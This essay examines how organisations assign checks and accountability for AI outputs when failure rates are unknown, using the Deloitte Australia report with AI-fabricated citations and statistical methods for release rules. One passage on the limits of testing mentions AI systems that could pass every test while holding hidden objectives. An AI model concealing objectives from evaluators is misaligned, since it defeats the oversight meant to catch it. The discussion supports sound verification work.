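# Assigning checks and accountability for AI outputs when failure rates are unknown

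## What a verification handoff is, and when a failure rate is unknown

Organisations now use AI-generated reports, code and customer answers, usually without knowing how often the AI fails at these tasks. Somebody still has to decide which outputs a person checks before use, what that person looks for, and who is accountable for errors. A report that the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte Australia delivered to the federal government in July 2025 shows how such decisions can go wrong. It cited works that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a court. The government later released much of the correspondence, so outsiders can trace how the errors passed from one party to the next.

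### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and computer system behind automated penalties for people on income support. The department agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte explained that its team also used generative AI just before issuing its documents, for two tasks it classed as publishing work. Staff had AI tools shorten a prepared summary of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on the government's automated recovery of welfare debts, and complete and format the draft citations.

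Deloitte trained staff to review all such material against its sources. The firm wrote that they did so, and that they corrected some errors but missed others. The client also checked the draft. On 1 July 2025 an official sent Deloitte twelve comments on the draft's footnotes and references, according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Nine were about broken links and three were about page numbers. The official did not ask in any of them whether a cited work existed. Deloitte dated the final report 4 July. The press has not named the partner responsible for it. The department put the report online on 14 August, according to its statement in Region.

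Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, then noticed that the report credited the constitutional lawyer Lisa Burton Crawford with a book Crawford had never written. Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media, according to an Associated Press story published by Castanet, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. On 22 August, the day the *Australian Financial Review* first asked about the references, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the newspaper asked about a quotation that the report placed at paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's orders in *Amato*. The orders contain neither the quotation nor paragraphs with those numbers. Rudge thought this error was more serious because the report was in effect an audit of the department's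 legal compliance.

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a fresh review, and on 26 September the firm delivered a corrected version with its findings and recommendations unchanged. The department had meanwhile demanded repayment of the final instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed. In the same letter, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released, a deputy secretary complained that Deloitte had never told the department that AI caused the errors. Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter on 14 October and accepted that staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025). *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), in the *Australian Financial Review*, reported that by December the responsible partner was leaving and the department's secretary believed that Deloitte had disciplined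 staff for failing to vet AI output. The department replaced the corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

A year after the first refund, Western Australia demanded its money back for another Deloitte report, a A$166,000 study of merging three universities. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes AI-generated references to nonexistent sources and an appendix that gave the total of two costs as A$399 million when they add up to A$659 million. Critics outside the government had again found the made-up references first. Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* reports that the state then suspended the firm from most of its public contracts for three months.

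### Handoffs, release and escalation

An output is anything an AI system produces that someone may use or act on. In the 2025 case, the shortened case summary and the completed citations were the outputs that caused trouble. A verification handoff is the point at which an output and the duty to check it pass from the output's producer to a checker or user. These outputs went through three handoffs: from the AI tools to the project team, from Deloitte to the department, and from the department to the public.

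Only the project team was explicitly required to compare the outputs with their sources, and it did so incompletely. The department had bought an independent review so that it could rely on someone else's checking. When Deloitte sent a draft media statement for approval on 22 August, an official declined to comment on it because it rested on "Deloitte's assurance processes and assertions". The department also said it did not know that AI had been used for the citations. That may explain the comments of 1 July, since a reader who assumes that a person copied the references from real sources will look for copying slips, such as a stray space in a web address.

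Release means letting people use an output without further checking. Deloitte released the citations when it issued the report, and the department released them again when it published the report. Escalation means sending an output to a person or body with more competence or authority instead of releasing it. If the team had sent the shortened *Amato* summary to a lawyer with access to the court's orders, that would have been an escalation, and the lawyer would probably have caught the invented paragraphs in minutes. Instead, Deloitte brought in its chief risk officer only after a journalist had started asking questions.

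### Accountability, blame and liability

Accountability, as the political scientist Mark Bovens described it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Deloitte had more than one forum. The department that commissioned its review could demand money back, and the Department of Finance was examining whether the firm had breached the government's supplier code of conduct. The commissioning department also had to account for itself to senators. The agenda in the Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) covers both its commissioning of the review and the use of AI in the report.

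Blame is a judgement that somebody acted wrongly. People can assign it without a forum or a hearing, and they can direct it at whoever was closest to the error. Senator Barbara Pocock objected that retiring one partner would not change the firm's culture. Her complaint was that a person had been blamed while the firm had not fully accounted for its own conduct. A checker who followed a sensible procedure and missed an error it could not catch owes an explanation but may deserve no blame.

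Legal liability is an enforceable duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty, and it depends on contracts and statutes. Deloitte repaid the instalment by agreement with its client. Its letters carry a notice that a professional-standards scheme limits its liability, and it told the Department of Finance that the affair was not an event with a material adverse impact under its supply agreement. Deloitte still had to explain how a judge came to be misquoted, whether or not its reading of the contract was right. People also dispute which person or body should give such an explanation when nobody could have checked everything.

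### Failure rates and failure distributions

A failure rate, sometimes called the error rate, is the share of outputs, in a stated use, that fall below a stated standard. The choice of standard can change the figure severalfold. After the first complaints, the department checked Deloitte's references and marked each "Accurate" or "Review required". In the list for the Statement of Assurance, a shorter companion to the final report, 13 of the 45 entries, or 29%, were marked "Review required". Several of those had trivial faults, such as a wrong publication date or two authors' names mixed up. In five entries, or 11%, the checker could not find the cited work or its supposed author had already confirmed that it did not exist. Both 29% and 11% are therefore correct failure rates for the same 45 entries, and testing only the links would have given another figure.

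A failure distribution describes how failures are spread across kinds of task, how severe they are, and how much they occur together. One nonexistent book by Crawford accounts for six separate footnotes in the final report. A checker could have caught all six by looking the book up once, but would probably have trusted all six after trusting one. The invented quotation adds little to any error count in a report with more than 140 footnotes, but it misstated the law to a government that had asked whether its system was working as intended.

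Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, which cites the Deloitte case, that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They also refuse to treat incident counts as rates when nobody has recorded the exposure, meaning how much the system was used. News coverage of Deloitte lacks this exposure figure. It describes a handful of flawed reports, but not how many reports the firm wrote with AI over the same period, and it misses any errors nobody has spotted. In October 2025 the Department of Finance asked Deloitte what it had done to assure itself that similar problems had not occurred, or did not remain undetected, in other engagements. To answer with a rate, the firm would have had to list its AI-assisted engagements and search them for unreported errors.

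### Three kinds of ignorance

People who call a failure rate unknown may mean one of three things. The simplest is that the rate is unmeasured, meaning the organisation could find it but has not done the work. Deloitte could have looked up a sample of the citations its in-house AI tool had completed, much as the department later did. Good methods for this exist, and the obstacles are cost and attention.

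A lapsed rate is a failure rate measured under conditions that no longer hold. Deloitte's in-house tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. A careful test of its citations in 2025 would give little assurance about a successor model, or about the same model with a different prompt. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence stays valid only while conditions remain materially unchanged, and that a change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow calls for retesting the affected parts. An organisation with a lapsed rate is in some ways worse off than one with no rate, because it may keep using the outdated number.

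The remaining situation is an open list of failures, in which nobody can write down all the ways an output might go wrong. Counting failures without a complete list is possible as long as checkers recognise a failure when they see one. The difficulty lies with the kinds they do not recognise, which enter the count as successes. A Western Australian official who had read about the 2025 case would have known to look for invented books. Nothing in that coverage would have prompted the same official to add up the costs in an appendix. (Stanciuc attributes the false references to AI but does not say what produced the wrong totals.)

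The economist Frank Knight made the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" only for cases where one can find a probability, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics on many similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike any others to form a group in which frequencies are meaningful. One of his examples of risk was the bursting of champagne bottles. Some burst in every cellar, but in a nearly constant and known proportion, so the producer can treat the loss as an ordinary cost.

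Only the open list of failures is clearly uncertainty in Knight's sense. An unmeasured rate is a risk that nobody has measured yet. A lapsed rate is also a risk, provided the organisation can measure it again before conditions next change. If models and tasks change faster than results accumulate, the cases never form a stable group and the situation moves closer to uncertainty. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) draws on the regulation scholar Julia Black to argue that certain AI technologies present deep uncertainty in Knight's sense, because neither the probability nor the impact of the harm can be calculated. Fry is writing about how states regulate whole technologies, and the argument applies only partly to office documents, where some failures, such as citing a book that doesn't exist, are easy to count.

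### An example report

In a hypothetical case, an analyst has an AI system draft a report containing 40 references, 12 calculated figures and 3 legal claims. A manager signs it and a client acts on it. A reference can fail because the work does not exist, or because the work exists but does not support the sentence that cites it. People may disagree about whether a work supports a sentence. In the Deloitte case, the academic who contacted the press thought that a real article by Terry Carney argued against the position for which Deloitte had cited it, and Deloitte called the supposed conflict "largely academic". A calculated figure can be wrong because of the arithmetic or the inputs, and a legal claim can misquote a court or misread it.

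The example report has 55 such items, and the failure rate depends on whether one counts items or whole reports. If each item independently had a 1% chance of failing, about 42% of such reports would contain at least one failure. If failures cluster, as the six Crawford footnotes did, fewer reports would be faulty, but the faulty ones would contain more failures. References also make up nearly three quarters of the items, so a rate averaged over all 55 would mostly measure references and reveal very little about the three legal claims, where a mistake might harm the client most. The firm could easily face every kind of ignorance in this one document. It may never have counted its false references, it may have tested the calculations before the model changed, and it may have no full list of the ways a legal claim can mislead.

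In rate-based checking, the firm estimates how often each type of item fails, then decides what to check based on that rate and the loss a failure would cause. In rule-based checking, also called protocol-based governance, the firm decides in advance who checks which items and on what evidence, without relying on an estimated failure rate.

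## The case for measuring the failure rate and setting checks by it

Supporters of rate-based checking want checks to go where they prevent the most loss, because checking takes time. An hour that a lawyer spends confirming accurate quotations is an hour that the firm cannot spend on riskier work. To decide where checks should go, an organisation has to know roughly how often each kind of output fails. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows similar reasoning. It defines risk by combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. It warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources, since no organisation can prevent every failure, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

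### When a check pays for itself

Suppose that an output fails with probability p, and that a failure costs the organisation L if nobody catches it. Releasing the output unchecked carries an expected loss of p × L. A check costs c and catches a failure with probability d, so the expected cost with the check is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The check is the cheaper option when

p × d × L > c.

The left side is the average loss the check prevents. Dividing both sides by d × L gives the break-even failure rate, c / (d × L), above which the check is worth running.

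In the example of the client report, suppose a lawyer charges $100 to check a legal claim and catches 80% of the false ones, and a false claim costs the firm $10,000. The check breaks even when 100 / (0.8 × 10,000), or 1.25%, of the claims are false. If 3% are false, each check prevents an average loss of $240 and is worth its price. If 1% are false, it prevents only $80, and the firm should release the claims unchecked. Now suppose an assistant can look up a reference for $2 and catches 95% of those that cite nonexistent works, and a false reference costs the firm $500. The break-even rate is then about 0.4%. At a failure rate of 1%, the firm should therefore check its references but release its legal claims unchecked, even though a false legal claim costs twenty times as much as a false reference.

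L should be the loss the firm avoids by catching a failure early, minus the cost of fixing it. Checkers can also turn correct outputs into wrong ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, accounts for this by using the failure rate after review instead of the chance of catching a failure. Under its formula, no single confidence cut-off suits every field in a document, because losses, review costs and reviewers' skill vary from field to field.

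Checkers also decide how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is a little less likely to turn up a failure. In its example, a checker needs five minutes on average to find a failure and ten to repair it, while missing one loses ten hours. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain a failure. A checker who knows the failure rate should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts fail, but less than a minute if 1% do. In both cases about 0.85% of drafts go out with a failure, so improving the AI makes the work faster but no more accurate until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked.

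Supporters can use the same model to argue for measuring the rate instead of guessing it. A checker who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value can save about 12 minutes per draft, but has a net loss of about 33 minutes after the extra failures are dealt with. One who believes it is ten times its true value loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo also had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When the reviewer knew the true failure rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo gave it a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. Lijo tested a single AI model with explicit costs in its prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence about human checkers.

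### When checkers are busy

A team may not have time for every check that is expected to save money. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that if a team can check at most k outputs, the cheapest policy is to check the k with the largest expected savings, leaving out any with no expected saving. Each extra check is then expected to save no more than the one before it. A manager can use this result to judge whether another checker would be worth the salary.

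Time spent on one check also delays everything else in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that delay to the cost of reviewing an AI draft, so the failure rate needed to justify review rises as reviewers get busier. If the lawyer's $100 check held up other work at a cost of $200, the total cost would be $300 and the break-even rate for legal claims would rise from 1.25% to 3.75%. Without an estimated failure rate, the firm could not tell which checks to drop on a busy day.

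### How many outputs to check before trusting a rate

An organisation can estimate p by having an expert judge a random sample of outputs. Suppose it will tolerate a failure rate of up to 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of finding no failures in 59 independent outputs would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.9%. Higher failure rates would make a clean sample less likely. An organisation that checks 59 outputs and finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 is slightly too small for 95% confidence, because the chance is then 5.1%.

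A single failure raises the requirement to 93 outputs. At a true rate of 5%, the chance of finding at most one failure in 93 is

0.95^93 + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92 ≈ 0.05,

and it falls just below 5% before rounding. The organisation must choose its sample size beforehand. If it plans to check 59 outputs, finds a failure and then extends the sample to 93, it gives a poor system a second chance to pass by luck.

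Testing several release rules creates a similar problem. A firm might compare ten cut-offs for an AI system's confidence score and release any output that scores above the cut-off. If every cut-off were too lax and the firm tested each at 95% confidence on separate samples, it would have about a 40% chance of approving at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, splits the 5% allowance for mistaken approvals evenly, giving each rule 0.5%. To approve a rule, the firm then needs 104 outputs without a failure.

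A system can meet the standard and still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1%, it has about a 55% chance of producing 59 clean outputs in a row. At a true rate of 4%, which is also within the tolerance, the chance is only 9%. Lower tolerances need much larger samples. To stop checking legal claims, the firm in the example would have to show that the claims fail less often than the break-even rate of 1.25%. That takes 239 correct claims in a row, or about 80 reports' worth at three claims each. For a limit of 0.1%, the calculation in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives 2,995 checks without a failure.

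### How Cho and Sun choose what to release

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, turn this kind of test into a full procedure for deciding which outputs need no human check. In the systems they consider, one AI model, the generator, writes an answer, and another, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and suggests corrections, which the generator can use to revise the answer over several rounds. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. The system releases the first answer that reaches the minimum score within the limit, and sends the task to a human expert if no answer does.

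Before using such a system without human review, the organisation works through five steps:

1. It chooses the highest failure rate it will tolerate among released answers, how confident it wants to be, which release rules to test and how many expert judgements to collect.
2. It runs the system on pilot tasks. Each task gets one of the minimum scores at random, and the system keeps revising until an answer reaches that score or the rounds run out.
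3. An expert labels each passing answer right or wrong. The organisation also records the tasks on which no answer passed, because it needs them to estimate how much work each rule would automate.
4. For each rule, it applies the exact binomial test, which gives the chance of seeing so few wrong answers if the true failure rate were equal to the tolerance. It then corrects for having tested many rules.
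5. Among the approved rules, it picks the one that it estimates would automate the most tasks. If it approves none, experts continue to handle every task.

One label can apply to several rules. If an answer first reaches a score of 0.95 in round three, every rule with that minimum score and a limit of three or more rounds would release the same answer. A rule with a minimum of 0.90 might have released a different answer in round two, so the label may not apply to that rule.

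The correction in step 4 is a weighted version of Holm's method. The organisation gives some rules a larger share of the allowance than others, and each approval frees some allowance for the rules not yet approved. Cho and Sun reserve a third of the allowance for rules that permit the maximum number of rounds, since these automate the most at any given score. They prove that, for any models, the chance of adopting a rule whose failure rate exceeds the tolerance stays within the chosen limit. The proof does not require the verifier's scores to be accurate or the organisation to know how either model works.

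### The financial question-answering study

Cho and Sun tried the procedure on MultiHiertt, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. A typical question asks for the growth rate of one line of sales in the year when another line was highest, so a system can choose the wrong year or table as well as miscalculate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini generated the answers and a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, scored them. In the pool of pilot questions, the share of correct answers rose from 53.60% in the first round to 88.65% in the tenth. Releasing every final answer would have meant a failure rate of 11.35%, more than double the study's 5% tolerance.

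They tested 30 rules, combining three minimum scores with limits of one to ten rounds, at an overall confidence of 90%. For each number of labels, they repeated the pilot 30 times and tried the chosen rules on 1,000 questions they had set aside. For comparison, they tested simpler rules that use no expert labels and release an answer once the verifier has given high scores several rounds in a row.

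| Way of deciding what to release | Tasks automated | Failure rate among released answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cho and Sun's procedure, 1,000 labels | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun's procedure, 3,000 labels | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun's procedure, 5,000 labels | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Score of 0.90 or more, three rounds in a row | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Score of 0.95 or more, five rounds in a row | 76.90% | 5.72% |
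| Score of 1.00, three rounds in a row | 1.30% | 0% |
| Score of 1.00, five rounds in a row | 0.10% | 0% |

The simpler rules either broke the 5% limit or automated almost nothing. The rule that required five scores in a row of at least 0.95 supports the case for measurement. It sounds strict but released too many wrong answers, and a manager without labelled answers could not have known this.

The averages for Cho and Sun's procedure hide an all-or-nothing pattern. With 1,000 labels, 27 of the 30 pilots approved no rule. The other three approved a rule that allowed ten rounds and required a perfect score. That rule automated 25% of the tasks, releasing answers to 250 of the 1,000 questions, and 3 of those answers were wrong. With 5,000 labels, 29 pilots chose the same rule, so more labels made approval more likely but did not lead to a better rule.

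Even a rule with a failure rate near 1.20% could need close to 5,000 labels to pass a 5% test, because most of the labels went to answers that had reached only the lower minimum scores. The study's figures imply that at most about 13% of the labels, or roughly 130 of the first 1,000, came from pilot tasks requiring a perfect score. After the correction for testing 30 rules, the perfect-score rule needed 88 labels without a failure, or 128 with one, to pass. At a failure rate of 1.20%, one or two failures are expected among 130 answers, so the rule usually missed approval.

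Labelling takes a lot of time. If labelling an answer takes as long as checking one in normal work, an organisation that automates a quarter of its tasks must process 20,000 tasks to recover the time spent on 5,000 labels. An organisation that already checks every output can avoid much of this extra work by recording the judgements its experts make anyway.

Cho and Sun repeated the study on 1,676 harder questions, which required several calculations or a conditional choice between tables. With a 5% tolerance and up to 800 labels, none of the pilots provided enough evidence to approve a rule, even though the perfect-score rule had a failure rate of only 1.48% in the pilot pool. With a 10% tolerance and 800 labels, that rule passed in 22 of the 30 pilots, and average automation reached 10.63%.

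Cho and Sun also prove that some of this labelling is unavoidable. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the tolerance and the true failure rate, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the labels. In their simulations, a gap of five percentage points required 600 labels and a gap of one point required 16,300. Choosing samples more cleverly does not change this relationship, and neither does running the AI more often, because extra runs do not reveal whether an expert would accept the answers. Improving the AI reduces both the number of failures and the number of labels needed to show that the failure rate is within the tolerance.

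### What the guarantee assumes

Cho and Sun's guarantee applies if the pilot tasks are independent and come from the same mix of work as later tasks. Independence can fail when outputs share a cause of error. For example, fifty invoices in one supplier's format may all pass or all fail, so counting them as fifty separate trials would overstate the evidence. The generator, the verifier and the release rule must also stay the same after the pilot. The organisation has to choose its tolerance, the rules to test, the weights and the number of labels before it sees any results.

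The guarantee also defines a correct answer as one the expert judges correct. In the financial study, the labels came from the benchmark's grading software. Cho and Sun corrected the software's rules and checked its grades against the original reports with help from an AI tool, and a researcher examined ambiguous cases. No working financial analysts labelled the answers, so the study tests the statistics more directly than it tests expert labelling in practice.

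Even when all these conditions hold, up to one pilot in ten may approve a rule that exceeds the tolerance, because the study set its confidence at 90%. The guarantee applies to the average failure rate among released outputs, which counts a misplaced decimal point in a minor figure the same as a loss reported as a profit. An organisation can set separate limits for the failures it most fears. The financial-document paper recommends one for each critical kind, such as a wrong amount or a payment out recorded as a payment in, and recommends barring the system from automatic processing if the evidence for any of them falls short.

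The break-even formula requires estimates of the failure rate, the loss, the cost of a check and the chance that the check works. It also assumes that the organisation cares only about average losses. If a single $10 million mistake could bankrupt a firm, the firm may reasonably buy checks that would not break even under the formula.

### Who does the measuring

Leaving each worker to decide when to check AI outputs can produce too little checking, even if everyone is careful and well informed. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh the effort of checking against what they personally gain from a correct result. In its main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the organisation, so a check can be worth the effort for the organisation but not for the worker who has to make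 it. Small differences in checking skill can also determine whether workers check AI outputs or accept them unchecked. If the organisation sets the rule, it can take its own losses into account.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation documents who is responsible for what, and its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risks. Under Map, it describes each use of AI, sets its risk tolerance and estimates the likelihood and size of possible harms. Under Measure, it tests the AI before and during use, in conditions like those of the real work. Under Manage, it acts on the results by reducing risks and improving its controls.

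In the client-report example, the partners would set a tolerance for false legal claims under Govern and Map, and a lawyer would label a sample of claims under Measure. The partners would then decide under Manage whether to release claims unchecked. NIST does not provide a tolerance, a sample size or a statistical test, so a method such as Cho and Sun's would have to supply them. NIST also expects organisations to document any risks they cannot measure. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes a version for banks, insurers and investment firms that appeared in February 2026. That version has 230 controls, more specific than NIST's, under the same four functions, and is also voluntary.

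Many companies, especially banks, separate these duties under a scheme called the three lines of defence. The first line is the staff who do the work and manage its everyday risks. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, which sets standards and challenges the first. Internal auditors form the third line and report to the board on whether the other two are doing their jobs. For AI outputs, the project team could follow the release rule and record failures, while the risk specialists set the tolerance and draw the sample. The auditors could then relabel some of the outputs to check the labels. NIST similarly recommends regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not develop the system. Deloitte, by contrast, had left checking its AI outputs to the first line.

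Dividing the work can also scatter the evidence. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes organisations in which risk, operations and business teams each monitor the same AI system for their own purposes, so no one has the full picture. Its example is two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report 94% accuracy. The first introduced the system through a randomised trial and recorded every case in which a doctor overrode it, while the second has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah argue that only the first hospital can confidently defend its decision to use the system.

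A measured failure rate also has to be kept up to date. Pan and colleagues propose a continuing programme borrowed from reliability engineering. Once an organisation has defined failure and the conditions of use, its engineers list how the system could fail, what would cause each failure, how someone would notice it and what would limit the damage. They test the system under normal conditions, then under deliberate stress, for instance by rewording requests or making a software tool time out. After release, they monitor the system and log each failure with its cause and repair. They can then compare failure rates before and after a repair to see whether it worked.

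The log must cover use as well as failures, as Pan and colleagues show with records of self-driving car tests on Californian roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Of the four companies they compared, Waymo had the most exits from autonomous mode, 224, and Zoox had the second fewest, 58. But Waymo had the lowest rate per thousand miles, 0.083, and Zoox had the highest, 0.593. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and keeping irreversible actions restricted until the controls have been shown to work in practice.

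Some supporters would adjust an AI system's authority continuously as evidence arrives. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models an organisation that blends the AI's recommendation with one from an established process and changes the AI's weight between decisions. The weight depends mainly on the AI's track record and the risks involved, and much less on the AI's stated confidence. In simulations comparing this policy with five simpler ones, it did best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler policy of staying close to the established process did better. A firm can blend investment recommendations, but the method doesn't suit written reports, where it might have to average two versions of a court quotation. For reports, the firm could instead change the share of outputs that people check.

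## The case for fixed checking rules when no rate can be trusted

A manager who has no trustworthy value for p cannot use the break-even formula. Under Cho and Sun's procedure, experts would then go on handling every task. Supporters of rule-based checking are just as cautious, but they want a busy organisation to settle its checks in advance, so that nobody has to guess at p on the day a report is due. Their argument has three steps:

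1. An organisation should not release an output because of a low failure rate if it has no good reason to trust that rate.
2. People often know what an error would cost, and how they could check for it, even when they do not know how likely it is.
3. The duty to check should therefore depend on the cost of an error and the means of checking for it.

### Consequences without probabilities

*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) defends the first step by citing the variation in published rates. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which it cites, found hallucination rates of 22% to 94% across 26 leading models. The accuracy of GPT-4o, one of the models behind Deloitte's tool, fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the evaluation conditions changed. The paper concludes that organisations must assume any output might be confidently wrong, and build verification, logging and escalation accordingly. The spread across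 models is weak evidence for this, because a firm could test the particular models it uses. The fall in GPT-4o's accuracy is better evidence, since it suggests that a rate from somebody else's test may differ greatly from the rate in a firm's own work.

Some failures may not show up in tests at all. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, argues that good test results cannot establish that an AI system has no hidden objectives, because a system could pass every test and still have them. *Position* restricts this argument to claims with very serious consequences, so it applies only loosely to a consultant's report. But a similar problem arises there when a sample of outputs happens to contain none of the cases the system gets wrong.

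The second step is easier to accept. A lawyer reading the *Amato* summary in the Deloitte report could see, without knowing a failure rate, that misquoting the judge could mislead a government about its legal duties, and that checking the court's orders would show what the judge had written. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that give work to AI systems, turns such judgments into a decision table. Without needing a failure rate, a team rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone could verify the result, and how much harm an error would do. The team also rates the AI's record on that type of task, and a system with no record counts as "unproven" however capable it is elsewhere.

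Even a low failure rate would not always remove the duty to check. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which sorts AI incidents by cause, puts 26% of them in a safety-and-compliance class, in which nothing stood between the output and a consequential action. It calculates that a model inventing citations only 0.1% of the time would still cause about one legal error per 1,000 requests. Incidents come to light because something went wrong, so the 26% does not measure how many errors a check would have stopped. The calculation also uses a rate, and a supporter of rate-based checking could accept it and ask how much harm each error does. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) goes further by proposing that regulators publish a maximum failure rate in place of procedural safeguards.

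Without p, the break-even formula gives no reason either to release an output or to check it, so the first step alone doesn't justify checking. Supporters need a reason to check when p is unknown, and one comes from decision theory.

### Maximin

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. The chooser takes the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose, as before, that checking a legal claim costs the firm $100 and a false claim that reaches the client costs it $10,000. Suppose also, for the moment, that the check catches every false claim and that correcting one is free.

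| Option | The claim is true | The claim is false | Worst outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release | $0 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Check first | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |

Under maximin the firm checks first. The table doesn't include the failure rate, so the choice is the same whether one claim in ten is false or one in ten million. At one in ten million, the check would prevent an average loss of a tenth of a cent, but the firm would still have to pay $100 for it. The firm would have to check even if it cost $9,900, since that is less than the $10,000 loss from a false claim.

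The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), accepted that it is a poor guide to most decisions. He thought it plausible where people have reason to disregard estimates of probability, where they care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and where the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. The three legal claims in the example report come close to meeting these conditions. The firm has no failure rate it trusts, it would save only $300 by skipping the checks, and a client could suffer badly from wrong advice. A broken web link in a footnote does not meet them, which is why most supporters of rule-based checking sort outputs by consequence before deciding how thoroughly to check them.

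The table also assumes that the checker never misses an error. The lawyer in the earlier example missed 20% of false claims. If the firm can rely on that figure, checking first reduces the average cost of a false claim from $10,000 to $100 + 0.2 × $10,000, or $2,100. If the firm knows nothing about how often the lawyer misses errors, the worst outcome of checking is that it pays $100 for the check and still sends out the false claim, losing $10,100. Releasing the claim unchecked loses at most $10,000, so strict maximin would favour release. A firm that does not trust its AI system's failure rate therefore needs some reliable information about how often its checker misses errors.

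### Checks that work whatever the failures look like

For some problems, computer scientists have found checks that come with a guarantee. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced the idea of a program checker in the late 1980s. A program checker is a second program that tests whether the first gave the right answer to one particular input. It may also run the first program on other inputs. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* sets out two conditions for it:

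- If the program is correct on every input, the checker always accepts its answer.
- If the program's answer to this input is wrong, the checker rejects it with very high probability.

The probability in the second condition comes from the checker's own random choices and does not depend on how often the program fails or what its failures have in common. The condition therefore holds equally for a program that makes one mistake a year and one designed to deceive. Blum and Kannan also wanted a checker to take much less time than solving the problem, so that it could not solve the problem again and repeat the original mistake.

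Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is a standard example. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for two grids with n rows and n columns. Faster methods exist, but they are more complicated and so more likely to contain programming errors. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that catches a wrong product without working out the right one. Suppose that a firm asks an AI system to multiply B by C, and the system returns A. The test has three steps:

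1. Toss a coin n times to make a list v of n numbers, each of them 1 or −1.
2. Multiply C by v, and then multiply B by the result.
3. Multiply A by v. If this differs from the result of step 2, reject A.

*Checking Matrix Multiplication* (Ragab, 2016) explains why this test is quick. Each step multiplies a grid by a single list of numbers, which takes about n² multiplications, so the test never multiplies two grids together.

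A small example shows how a wrong answer can pass one round and fail the next. Let B have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let C have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the AI system returns A with the rows (19, 22) and (44, 49). Its two errors cancel in the sum of the second row. If the coins give v = (1, 1), then Cv = (11, 15) and B(Cv) = (41, 93). Av is also (41, 93), so the wrong answer passes. If they give v = (1, −1), then B(Cv) = (−3, −7) but Av = (−3, −5), so the test rejects the answer. Two of the four possible lists v expose the error.

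No wrong product can do better than that. Let D be the grid of errors, A − BC. If A is wrong, at least one entry of D is not zero. Call that entry d, and suppose that it stands in row i and column j. Row i of Dv then equals d times the jth number in v, plus terms that the jth coin toss does not affect. Toss that coin last. Its two possible results give totals that differ by 2d, so they cannot both be zero, and a total other than zero exposes the error. A wrong product therefore passes a round with probability at most 1/2. If the checker tosses new coins for each round, a wrong product passes 20 rounds with probability at most

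(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576,

which is less than one in a million.

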